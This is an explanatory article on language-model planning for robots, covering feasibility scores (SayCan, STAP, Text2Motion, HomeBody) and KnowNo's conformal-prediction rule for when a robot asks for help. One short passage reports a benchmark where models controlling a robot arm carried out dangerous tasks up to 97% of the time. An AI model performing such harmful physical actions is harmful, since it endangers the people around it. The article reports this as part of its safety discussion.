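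STAP, the method of Agia and colleagues, scores the whole sequence. It takes a list of skills from some other planner and decides how to perform each one, for example where to grip and how far to pull. Each skill has a Q-function, a value function that takes the chosen action as an additional input. Here Q(s, a) is the chance that the skill succeeds if the robot performs action a in state s. For a sequence of H skills,

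p(all succeed) = E[Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)]

Only the present state, s₁, is known. A learned dynamics model predicts s₂, the state after the first action, and then each later state in the same way. Multiplying the skills' success probabilities assumes that, given the state and action, each skill's success is independent of the others'.

Adding the values would not work. Agia and colleagues compare a plan of ten steps with a value of 0.9 each to a plan of nine steps with a value of 1 and one step with a value of 0. Both add up to 9, but the first plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while the second is certain to fail.

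The program samples many combinations of actions, calculates the product for each and keeps the best. It can start from the actions that the skills' own policies suggest and vary them at random, so it doesn't have to search every possible grip. A refined version repeats the sampling around the best combinations found so far.

A search for the highest product will also find states where a Q-function's value is too high. Agia and colleagues therefore estimate how uncertain each value is, so that the planner can discard plans that depend on uncertain values. In their experiments, which included a real robot, the product approximated the true feasibility of a plan, and using it to choose actions made the robot less shortsighted.

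STAP still needs somebody to supply the list of skills. *Text2Motion* gets it from a language model. One of its instructions is to get two primary-colored objects onto a rack. A red object is already there and a blue one is out of reach, so the robot has to pick up the hook, pull the blue object closer, pick it up and place it on the rack. The planner can look for such a sequence in two ways:

- It can ask the language model for several complete plans, work out the best actions for each with STAP, discard plans that don't reach the predicted goal, and keep the one most likely to succeed.
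- It can build the plan one skill at a time. The language model proposes a few next skills, and the planner multiplies each one's usefulness by its feasibility, adds the winner, predicts the resulting scene and continues from there until the goal is met.

The first method needs only one call to the language model to generate plans, but it fails when there are many sensible plans and the robot can carry out only a few of them. The second method uses a product much like SayCan's, but the robot doesn't move until the plan is complete. Text2Motion combines the two methods.

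Text2Motion solved 82% of a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners, but the tasks favored a planner that looks ahead. Looking ahead helps much less when a robot fetches a soda can from an open counter, because almost any grip will do. Text2Motion also needs the positions of all relevant objects from a separate perception system, and a model that predicts how each skill changes the scene. Errors in these predictions can build up over a long plan.

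In his 2026 thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia presents both methods as parts of one problem, which is to estimate the probability that a whole sequence succeeds and then maximize that probability. Even the best available sequence may be unlikely to succeed. If no combination of grip and pull works more than 30% of the time, planning alone can't do better, and the robot needs a new skill or another route to the goal.

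### Reacting to failures, and grounding single words

Some skills will fail even when the plan is good. If the robot drops a sponge, SayCan's basic loop still lists picking it up as a completed step in the prompt. Inner Monologue, a 2022 extension of SayCan from Google, corrects this by adding text feedback to the prompt. After each skill, a success detector records whether the skill worked, and a scene description can list the objects now in view. The language model reads this feedback before choosing the next step, so it can retry a failed grasp or look for another sponge.

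A second attempt helps a lot when failure does no damage. If attempts are independent, a skill that works 80% of the time succeeds within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The success detector must also be right. If it reports a success that didn't happen, the planner moves on to the next step as if the skill had worked, as SayCan did.

In the hook example, feedback arrives too late to prevent the mistake and may not identify it. The detector correctly reports that the pull failed, but the earlier grip caused the failure, and a planner given only that report may try the pull again. Text2Motion outperformed both Inner Monologue and SayCan by a wide margin on tasks of this kind. Newer monitors can detect problems while a skill is still running. Agia's thesis includes methods that check a running policy for inconsistent movements or a lack of progress, without training on recorded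 failures.

Grounded Decoding (Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the affordance to one word at a time instead of a whole skill. Suppose a language model has written "pick up the" and gives "cloth" a probability of 0.5, "sponge" 0.3 and "mop" 0.2. An object detector gives the same words 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The products are 0.025, 0.27 and 0.01, so the program writes "sponge". The method needs no fixed list of skills, but the robot must still be able to carry out the resulting sentence.

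Choosing word by word is also greedy, so the program may commit to "pick up" before it is clear that the only useful object is too heavy to lift. This probably explains why Grounded Decoding did better when it kept several partial sentences as candidates.

### HomeBody: the model chooses first and the robot checks afterwards

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) does not use the affordance score. It connects GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a kitchen new to the robot. The robot first explores the room, and Astra uses the recordings to build a digital copy. Stored images linked to positions in the room later help the system find things that are out of view. Astra then calls skills directly, without a VLA in between, to drive the robot to a place, pick things up, put them down, open drawers and take objects out of them.

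A detailed account in the Chinese technology press, 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, explains how the robot checks feasibility when Astra wants to pick something up:

1. Astra selects the skill, a hand and a point in the camera image.
2. Software on the robot's side separates the object at that point from its background, measures its distance with a stereo camera and calculates a grasp.
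3. A motion planner draws a path for the arm. It looks for valid joint angles all along the path and checks the whole space the arm will sweep through for collisions.
4. During the approach, the software tracks the object and corrects the movement.
5. If the hand closes without making contact, the skill tries another grasp or another place to stand. After a limited number of attempts, it reports the reason for the failure to Astra, which decides what to do next.

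In SayCan, a low affordance influences the choice of skill, whereas HomeBody's geometric check comes after the choice and can only stop it. A poor choice therefore wastes time, since each decision by Astra takes seconds, but the planner doesn't have to score every skill in every round. The check also covers only the current movement, so it can't favor the hook's less secure grip to help with the later pull. Astra has to do any planning ahead of that kind.

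Huh and colleagues demonstrate two tasks. In one, the robot gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away spoiled cartons. In the other, it fetches medicine from a drawer it had seen earlier and discards a carton. These recordings show that the system can do such work in one kitchen, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many attempts were made. 雷峰网 notes that the hand's motors heat up during long tasks and that the robot can't wipe a table because its skill library doesn't include wiping.

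### Whether stronger models still need a separate estimate

Astra has set records on robot benchmarks without a value function for each skill. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 81.9% of trials on RoboDojo, a tabletop benchmark, and 87.3% on DexJoCo, which tests dexterous hands. It could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

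A fixed menu of movements can even limit such a model. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. When Astra chose among preset movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on the simpler test. When it controlled the robot directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% on the harder test, where conventional control software managed 30%. Because the two tests differ, the figures don't isolate the effect of the menu. Each episode of direct control cost about five dollars.

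Much of this success still depends on knowledge about the body, which is now stored in the model's notes and programs or in its weights. Before the benchmark tests, Astra used the demonstrations to write itself notes and programs, including grasp positions, ways to tell whether a step had worked, and remedies for common failures. This preparation raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks from the humanoid benchmark SIMPLE. *HITCH* (2026) instead trains the knowledge into the model's weights. A vision-language model completed 51% of SIMPLE episodes after training on five basic humanoid tasks, and 95% after also training on five examples of each SIMPLE task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) includes preparation similar to Astra's in its benchmark. Each model practices a task five times and keeps only its own notes and code for the scored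 attempts.

Lou and colleagues tested whether an explicit description of the robot's body helps a vision-language model control it. Their system, KnowBody, starts from one recorded movement unrelated to the task and builds a partial description of how the robot's motions and parts produce effects. The model can consult this description and revise it after new evidence, while the model's weights stay fixed. In 32 trials on four real-robot tasks, completion was 75% with the description and 25% with the ordinary interface. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that a general model doesn't already know enough about every body it controls.

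Astra's abilities are also very uneven. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) gives Astra's scores, averaged over two runs, on simulated humanoid tasks that each have a threshold for success.

| Task | Threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 800 | 954 |
| Walk | 700 | 849 |
| Push | 700 | 877 |
| Door | 600 | 142 |
| Cabinet | 2,500 | 274 |
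| Kitchen | 4 | 0 |

机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a simpler test with a robot arm that supports the same conclusion. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. A planner needs a success estimate for each skill before it commits to a step, because a high average success rate doesn't reveal such differences. Recording twenty attempts per skill would give a rough estimate with little effort.

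Estimating what the robot can do matters more when failures have worse consequences. In a simulator where failed attempts do no harm, a planner can find out what is possible by trying. With ten times the usual number of steps, Astra's success on RoboDojo roughly tripled, largely because it noticed failed actions and tried again. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that on real robots, safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in time made it much harder to improve success by taking more steps. Astra also often struggled to tell whether an action had physically succeeded or why a task had failed, and it couldn't reliably recover from irreversible mistakes.

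In the same work, success rose when Astra reviewed a VLA's proposed movements before the robot made them, but this took considerable extra computation. This reverses SayCan's arrangement, in which the language model proposed steps and the robot's value functions checked them. The evidence suggests that strong models do not need a score for every skill in every round. Checking a step before the robot takes it still seems worthwhile, especially when the robot cannot undo it.

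### Feasible steps that do harm

An affordance measures only whether the robot can do something. A capable robot has a probability close to 1 of successfully putting the metal bowl in the microwave, which raises the step's score in SayCan's product. Improving the robot's skills raises the affordance of harmful steps as well as useful ones. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports on a safety benchmark in which leading models controlling a robot arm carried out dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time.

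Planning the whole sequence in advance helps somewhat with safety. Text2Motion points out that a planner that commits to one skill at a time produces no complete plan to test against safety criteria before the robot moves. Someone still has to write those criteria, because an estimate of success doesn't measure harm.

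## Setting the rule for when to ask

A robot that can lift either of two bowls still has to find out which one the person wants. With KnowNo, the language model assigns a probability to each of several possible next steps, and the robot keeps the steps whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one step is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with the two bowls. The model gives 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal bowl in. Its other two suggestions, which would put a bowl in a waste bin, get 0.08 and 0.03. With a threshold of 0.21, both microwave steps remain, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" With a threshold of 0.42, it would have put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking. KnowNo calculates the threshold from example situations with known correct answers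 and from the share of failures the user will accept, written ε (epsilon).

### Turning the next step into a multiple-choice question

KnowNo calls the language model twice for each step. The first prompt describes the robot's surroundings, lists the objects in view and gives the request. It also contains worked examples, each with a request and four possible next steps. In one example, an orange soda and a Pepsi are on the counter, and a person wants "that drink" in the top drawer. The four steps pair each drink with each of two drawers, illustrating that the options should differ in meaning and not just in wording. The model then writes four options for the new request.

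The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. The second prompt contains the same scene and request, the options labeled A to E, and an instruction to give the letter of the correct one. The program reads the probability that the model gives to each letter and uses it as that option's score, so the model doesn't need to write an answer.

The fifth option is necessary because the four suggestions may all be wrong. It ensures that every list has a correct answer, which the guarantee described below requires. If the person wants none of the four suggestions, they tell the robot what to do instead.

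Shuffling the options matters because a language model may be biased toward certain letters regardless of what they stand for. Ren and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was biased toward D and E over A and B. If "an option not listed here" were always option E, a bias toward that letter would look like doubt about the other four. Shuffling spreads the bias over all the options but doesn't remove it.

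### Why KnowNo scores letters and not sentences

Each letter is a single token, so a long option is no longer at a disadvantage. This matters especially when the ambiguity affects an option's length. In one simulated task, a person asks for "a handful of receptacles" to the right of a blue block. One option names two bowls and another names three. If whole sentences were scored, the second option would tend to get a lower probability because it is longer, even if the person is just as likely to mean three bowls.

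Like SayCan's skills, a plan can be worded in several ways. If the model splits its probability among these wordings, it may look uncertain even though the robot would do the same thing in each case. An earlier method samples many answers and groups those with the same meaning, which takes a lot of computation. KnowNo instead has the model write one sentence for each of the most likely meanings, and adds "an option not listed here" to cover the rest. Each option has a letter, so the model's probability for an option goes to that letter instead of being split among paraphrases.

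Ren and colleagues tested how much the letters help, using a simulated tabletop with three blocks and three bowls. Each request was unclear because it described an object loosely (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), left the position open ("next to the green bowl") or left the number open ("a few blocks"). For comparison, they scored each option as a whole sentence, either by its probability or by its perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. The target success rate was 85% throughout, and the table shows how often the robot asked for help.

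| What was unclear | Variance of option lengths | Letters | Sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Position | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Number | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

With sentence scores, the robot asked every time the number was unclear. It also kept more of the five options in its prediction set, an average of 4.06 instead of 2.17, so the person would have had to choose from nearly the whole list.

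Sentence scores did the most harm where the options varied most in length, as one would expect from length bias. But correcting for length didn't help in any of the three groups, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate. This seems plausible, since language models see many multiple-choice questions in training.

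### Choosing the threshold from examples

One simple rule is to add options, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to 1 − ε. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, this would include the correct option at the desired rate. The probabilities usually aren't exactly right, and the rule then fails, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

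KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and other statisticians introduced in 1999. It treats the model's probabilities as rough scores and checks them against situations where the right answer is known:

1. An engineer collects N example situations, runs the multiple-choice procedure on each and marks the correct option. These situations are the calibration set.
2. For each situation, the program calculates a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option.
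3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This score is written q̂ ("q-hat").
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. The options it keeps are the prediction set.

A high nonconformity score means that the model assigned a low probability to the right answer. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, an apple and a dirty sponge are on the counter, and the person says, "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The model assigns a probability of 0.56 to the correct action, putting the apple in the compost bin, so the score is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

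Suppose an engineer has 19 example situations with these invented scores, already in order:

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.43, 0.49, 0.55, 0.59, 0.63, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78, 0.86, 0.95

A person now asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. The model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.36 to the metal one. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin gets 0.08, putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin gets 0.04, and "an option not listed here" also gets 0.04. What the robot does depends on ε:

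| ε | Position in the list | q̂ | Threshold (1 − q̂) | Options kept | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10th | 0.43 | 0.57 | none | asks |
| 0.4 | 12th | 0.55 | 0.45 | plastic bowl | acts |
| 0.2 | 16th | 0.70 | 0.30 | plastic bowl, metal bowl | asks |
| 0.05 | 19th | 0.95 | 0.05 | both bowls, recycling bin | asks |
| 0.01 | 20th | none | 0 | all five | asks |

If the user accepts failure in 40% of cases, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl, but if the user accepts only 20%, it asks. At an accepted failure rate of ε = 0.01, the rule requires the 20th score, but there are only 19, so the robot has to keep every option. With N examples, the smallest ε that gives a usable threshold is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 examples and about 0.0025 for 400.

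At ε = 0.5 the threshold is so high that no option reaches it. KnowNo acts only if exactly one option is left, so the robot asks here too, but it has no options to offer. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) shows that empty sets can arise when the required coverage is low. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct option. An empty set often means that the user could demand a higher success rate. The paper's simplest remedy is to fall back on the most probable option, which cannot lower coverage.

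Calibration can't correct a single confident mistake. If the model gives the metal bowl 0.95 and the person means the plastic one, the set at ε = 0.2 contains only the metal bowl, and the robot puts it in the microwave. But frequent mistakes of this kind in the example situations change the threshold. Suppose the model had given the correct option only 0.03 in five of the 19 situations. The five highest scores, including the 16th, would be 0.97, and the threshold would drop from 0.30 to 0.03. The robot would keep almost every option and ask almost every time, as it should with such an unreliable model.

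### Why the set contains the correct option often enough

If the robot faces a twentieth situation from the same source as the 19 examples, that situation also has a nonconformity score, but the robot can't calculate it without knowing which option is correct. The correct option is in the prediction set exactly when this score is no higher than q̂.

Suppose all 20 scores are ranked from smallest to largest and no two are equal. The new situation differs from the examples only in having come last, so its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. With ε = 0.2, q̂ is the 16th smallest of the example scores. The new score is below q̂ if it ranks among the first 16, which has a probability of 16/20, or 80%. With ε = 0.4, the probability is 12/20, or 60%.

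For any number of examples, the same argument gives

1 − ε ≤ p(correct option is in the set) ≤ 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1)

The lower limit also holds if some scores are equal. The upper limit shows that the method isn't much more cautious than necessary. With 400 examples, coverage exceeds the target by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

The proof requires the new situation and the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same source meet this condition, but the situations a robot faces after moving to a very different kitchen may not.

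The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the language model's quality, which affects only how useful the sets are. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give the promised coverage, but the sets would contain a large random selection of the options. In Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 still reached the target despite its bias toward certain letters, but the robot had to ask for help more often.

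### From the right option to the right action

Coverage is a property of a list of options, whereas a user cares about what the robot does. Suppose for now that each request has one correct option. The prediction set can then lead to three outcomes:

- The set contains only the correct option, and the robot carries it out.
- The set contains the correct option and at least one other. The robot asks, and the person picks the correct one. If this is "an option not listed here", the person says what they want.
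- The set doesn't contain the correct option. The robot does the wrong thing, or it asks and the person finds no suitable answer and stops it.

The robot fails only when the correct option is missing, which happens in at most a fraction ε of situations. It therefore succeeds in at least 1 − ε of them, provided that the person always answers correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the text the model receives describes the scene correctly.

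KnowNo's guarantee covers plan success, but the robot must also be able to carry out each step, so the affordances discussed in earlier sections still matter. The kitchen robot used by Ren and colleagues had skills that worked about 86% of the time. If such failures are independent of the choice of step, a robot that chooses correctly in 85% of situations completes the task in about 73%. The robot therefore still needs reliable skills or a good estimate of when they will fail.

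The guarantee is also an average over all situations. Suppose 90% of requests are clear and 10% are ambiguous. If the set always contained the correct option for clear requests and never for ambiguous ones, coverage would be 90%, but the robot would fail every time it most needed to ask. KnowNo's rule is unlikely to do this badly, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that fixed thresholds of this kind tend to give too little coverage in hard cases and too much in easy ones.

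In an example from Ren and colleagues, a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips are on the counter, and a person asks the robot to put "the soda" in "the drawer". Either soda and either drawer would fit the request, but KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer. This happened to be what the person meant, though Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. A single remaining option therefore doesn't show that the request was clear.

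An engineer can reduce the problem by calibrating separately for each kind of request. Each group gets its own threshold and guarantee, but it needs its own examples, and the robot must be able to tell which group a new request belongs to. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that this division can't continue down to individual situations. A method that guaranteed the same coverage for each one, whatever the source of the data, would generally have to keep most of the options.

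### A guarantee for the calibration set the robot has

The proof also averages over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but a real robot usually has only one. If its examples happened to be easy, the scores are too low and the threshold is too high, so the robot asks too rarely for as long as it uses that threshold. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the ordinary guarantee controls only the average coverage, not how often an unlucky calibration set leads to lower coverage.

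Statisticians can calculate how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Coverage for a given set is the share of all possible situations whose score is no higher than q̂, which is the percentile of q̂ among all possible scores. If the scores vary continuously, the percentiles of random examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however good the model is. Coverage then behaves like the k-th smallest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, where k is the position of q̂ in the sorted list. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses this argument to show that coverage follows a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution.

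With 19 calibration examples and ε = 0.2, average coverage is 80%, but about 13% of calibration sets give less than 70%. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, coverage typically deviates from 85% by only 1.8 percentage points, though nearly half of calibration sets still give less than 85%.

Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter guarantee, which comes from Vovk. They calibrate with a smaller error level, ε̂, chosen so that an unlucky calibration set has a probability of at most δ (delta). For a given calibration set, the following then holds with probability 1 − δ:

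coverage ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), where v = (N + 1) × ε̂, rounded down

Beta⁻¹(δ; …) is the value that coverage falls below with probability δ. Ren and colleagues use 400 calibration examples and δ = 0.01, so they accept a 1% risk that their calibration set gives coverage below that value.

For a target of 85%, Vovk's version of the guarantee can be checked with binomial probabilities. Suppose the robot uses the 357th smallest score as q̂. Its coverage is below 85% only if at least 357 of the 400 example scores lie in the lowest 85% of all possible scores. That leaves at most 43 in the top 15%, compared with an expected 60. The probability of 43 or fewer is 0.84%, which is within the 1% limit. If the robot used the 356th score instead, up to 44 scores could lie in the top 15%, and the probability would be 1.25%, which is too high.

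The robot should therefore use the 357th smallest score. The ordinary rule with ε = 0.15 would use the 341st. In the formula above, v is 44, so the adjusted error level is 44/401, or about 0.11. Vovk also gives a shortcut that needs no binomial table:

ε̂ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

In this case it gives about 0.074, which is safe but more cautious than necessary.

The stricter guarantee raises average coverage to 357/401, or 89%, so the robot will keep more options and usually ask more often than an average of 85% would require. More examples reduce this excess. With 1,000 examples, roughly the number Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for most purposes, the adjusted error level would be about 0.12. Labelling does not take very long, at least for simple tasks. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for 400 situations with one step each.

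### Tasks with several steps

Suppose a robot has to sort three items and plans again after each one. If its prediction set contained the correct option 85% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, all three sets would contain it only 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. Requiring 95% at each step would guarantee at least 85% for the whole task, because the chance of a miss at any of the three steps would be at most 3 × 5%, or 15%. But Ren and colleagues consider guarantees based on such sums too conservative. The steps of one task also can't be treated as independent random examples, because what the robot does at one step affects what it finds at the next.

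KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one example. For each task in the calibration set, the program records the probability of the correct option at every step and keeps the lowest. If the correct options had probabilities of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.72, the task's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The rest of the calibration is the same as before, and the rank argument now applies to whole tasks.

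In principle, the prediction set now contains complete plans. A plan belongs to it if the lowest probability among its steps reaches the threshold. With five options at each of three steps, there are 125 possible plans, and the robot can't score them all in advance because it hasn't yet seen the later situations. If the threshold is 0.30, it can instead keep the options with a probability of at least 0.30 at each step. This is equivalent because the lowest of several probabilities is at least 0.30 exactly when all of them are. The correct plan is therefore in the set of complete plans exactly when the correct option is in the set at every step.

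This is why the lowest probability is more suitable than, say, the product, which in the example above is 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.72, or about 0.36. A robot that used the product would need to know the probabilities at the later steps to decide whether to keep an option at the first step.

The guarantee holds even though the calibration examples only show what the robot sees when all earlier steps were correct. Until its first mistake, the robot is in the same kind of situation as the examples, and the chance that it ever makes a mistake during a task is at most ε. After a mistake, it may face a situation unlike any of the examples, but the task already counts as a failure.

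The robot usually asks more questions on longer tasks. The lowest of ten probabilities tends to be lower than the lowest of three, so the threshold drops and the robot keeps more options at every step. Longer tasks also take longer to label. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 tasks with several steps.

### Requests with more than one good answer

If someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the counter, either may be fine. It is then enough for the prediction set to contain one of them. For each such example in the calibration set, a person marks all the acceptable options, and the program computes the nonconformity score from the most probable one. If the Coke has probability 0.45 and the Sprite 0.35, the score is 1 − 0.45, or 0.55. It follows from the rank argument that the set for a new situation contains the most probable acceptable option at the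 chosen rate.

This avoids some unnecessary questions. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen examples, a person asked for a fruit when an apple and an orange were on the counter. KnowNo kept only the apple, so the robot could pick it up without asking. But the method doesn't identify which options are acceptable. With a threshold of 0.30, the robot in the soda example would keep both drinks and ask, even if the person would be happy with either.

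When the robot asks about a single-step task, the person can choose any acceptable option. In a longer task, the choice also affects later steps. Suppose the robot has to pick up three blocks in any order, and the model gives a probability of 0.50 to starting with the blue block and 0.30 to starting with the green one. To build the calibration example, the program follows the most probable acceptable option at each step, so it starts with the blue block and scores the next step from there.

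If the person now tells the robot to start with the green block, the task takes a path that the calibration example would not have taken. The model may be less certain on that path, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. For the guarantee to hold, the person must pick the acceptable option with the highest probability. Since people can't be expected to know the model's probabilities, Ren and colleagues list the options in order of probability and ask the person to choose the first acceptable one.

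### Small sets are not the same as few questions

Ren and colleagues treat minimizing help as minimizing the average number of options in the prediction set. Sadinle and colleagues prove that, if the scores are the true probabilities of the options, a single threshold gives the smallest average set for the required coverage. Each option the robot keeps adds one to the size of that situation's set and raises coverage in proportion to its probability of being correct. An option with a probability of 0.40 in one situation is therefore a better choice than one with 0.25 in another. A single threshold keeps the most probable options across all situations, so it reaches the required coverage with the fewest options.

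Ren and colleagues think that the scores of large language models may come close to true probabilities, though GPT-3.5's preference for certain letters shows that they don't always. If the scores are wrong, coverage still holds, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

Even with perfect scores, minimizing the average set size doesn't minimize the help rate, which is the share of steps or trials in which the robot asks. Suppose that in ten situations, one method produces six sets with one option and four sets with two. The average size is 1.4, and the robot asks four times. Another method produces eight sets with one option and two sets with five. The average size is 1.8, but the robot asks only twice. A person who dislikes interruptions would probably prefer the second method, although each question lists five options instead of two.

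In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) developed a score to reduce the number of sets with more than one option. In its pure form, the score keeps only the top option if that option is probable enough, and otherwise keeps all of them. Once the robot has to ask, extra options raise coverage without adding questions. Because keeping every option can make the sets very long, the researchers also give some weight to set size.

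They tested these scores on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions with four answer choices each, using the probabilities that the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to the answer letters. The required coverage was 95%.

| Aim of the score | Average set size | Sets with more than one option |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average set (the score KnowNo uses) | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Fewest sets with more than one option | 2.63 | 54.4% |
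| Compromise between the two | 2.48 | 58.7% |

With the compromise score, a robot would ask about 13% less often than with KnowNo's score, and its average set would be only 2% larger. These figures come from exam questions, not requests to a robot, so the reduction in a kitchen could be larger or smaller. The coverage guarantee is the same for all three scores because the rank argument works for any score the engineer fixes before calibration.

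## Measured success, and ways to ask less often

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in 2023 on a simulated table and on three real robots, and counted both successes and requests for help. Success rates were close to the targets or slightly above them, but the real robots asked for help on more than half of their steps. Later researchers have looked for ways to make robots ask less often.

### The simulated table

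In the tabletop simulation, where requests were vague about a description, a position or a number, Ren and colleagues ran each method 200 times on each kind of request, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the language model. They compared KnowNo with five simpler rules:

- Simple Set uses KnowNo's letter probabilities but, instead of a calibrated threshold, adds up the most probable options until they reach 1 − ε.
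- Ensemble Set runs the model 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. It treats the share of runs that chose an option as that option's probability, and then adds options in the same way.
- Prompt Set tells the model to write out every option that could be right.
- Binary has the model write its most likely step and then the word "Certain" or "Uncertain".
- No Help always carries out the most probable option.

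KnowNo stayed closest overall to the target success rate of 85%, and the other methods missed it by more as the requests became more ambiguous. Prompt Set reached only 35% when the position was unclear. Prompt Set, Binary and No Help also don't let the user choose a success rate.

KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set at the same success rate, by as much as 24% on the more ambiguous requests. Both start from the same probabilities, so the difference comes from the rule for choosing which options to keep. Suppose the best option has a probability of 0.80 and the next one 0.06. Simple Set needs a total of 85%, so it keeps both options and the robot asks for help, even though the second is very unlikely. With a threshold of 0.21, KnowNo keeps only the first option and the robot acts without asking.

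The simulation was easier than a home in one respect, because the worked examples in the prompt matched the kind of ambiguity being tested. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) reports this from correspondence with Ren's team. A household robot doesn't know in advance whether the next request will be vague about a position or a number. Mullen and Manocha used a single prompt for all three kinds of ambiguity in their own tests.

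### Three real robots

In the first test on a real robot, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes. The person's answers followed a fixed list of 14 liked toys and 14 disliked ones. The prompt included only ten of these preferences, so the robot often had to guess or ask. The target success rate for the whole task was 75%.

In the second test, a wheeled robot fetched, put away or threw out things in an office kitchen. The target success rate was 85%. Some requests were clear, and some had several good answers. For example, "something with a kick" could mean an energy drink or jalapeño chips. Other requests were potentially dangerous, such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave.

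Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set in simulation until its plans were right as often as KnowNo's, so that they could compare how many questions the robot asked with each method.

| Test | Method | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% |
| Sorting | No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
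| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

Help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting test, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of the trials. This is close to what we would expect from the rate per step. If the robot asks at 58% of steps and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one question in three steps is 1 − 0.42³, or 93%. Simple Set asked in every trial. Without the adjustment, at the same ε as KnowNo, it would have asked at 87% of steps.

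In the sorting experiment, KnowNo produced correct plans in 38 of 50 trials, or 76%, against a target of 75%. Fifty trials are too few to show how closely it meets that target, since 38 correct plans would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 63% and 86%. The arm dropped or missed an object in one of the 38 trials with correct plans, leaving 37 completed tasks.

Movement errors reduced task success more in the kitchen, where the robot's skills worked about 86% of the time. With help, 87% of plans were correct, and multiplying the two rates gives 75%, close to the measured task success of 76%. Without help, 62% of plans were correct, which gives 53%, compared with a measured 51%. Asking for help raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points but could not prevent failed grasps. Guaranteeing that the robot completes 85% of tasks would require a calibration that also covers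 movement.

The third robot had two arms, each of which could reach only part of the table. Every request in this test was unclear. For example, a person might ask the robot to pass the mango without saying which side of the table they were on. KnowNo planned correctly in 84% of cases and asked for help in 92%. In ten trials on the real robot, it succeeded nine times and asked nine times. The high help rate is appropriate because the robot had no other way to find out what the person wanted.

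### Why a weaker model leads to more questions

Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen requests through GPT-3.5, without moving the robot. Plan success was again 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Calibration maintains the success rate even when the model's scores are worse, but the robot then has to ask for help more often.

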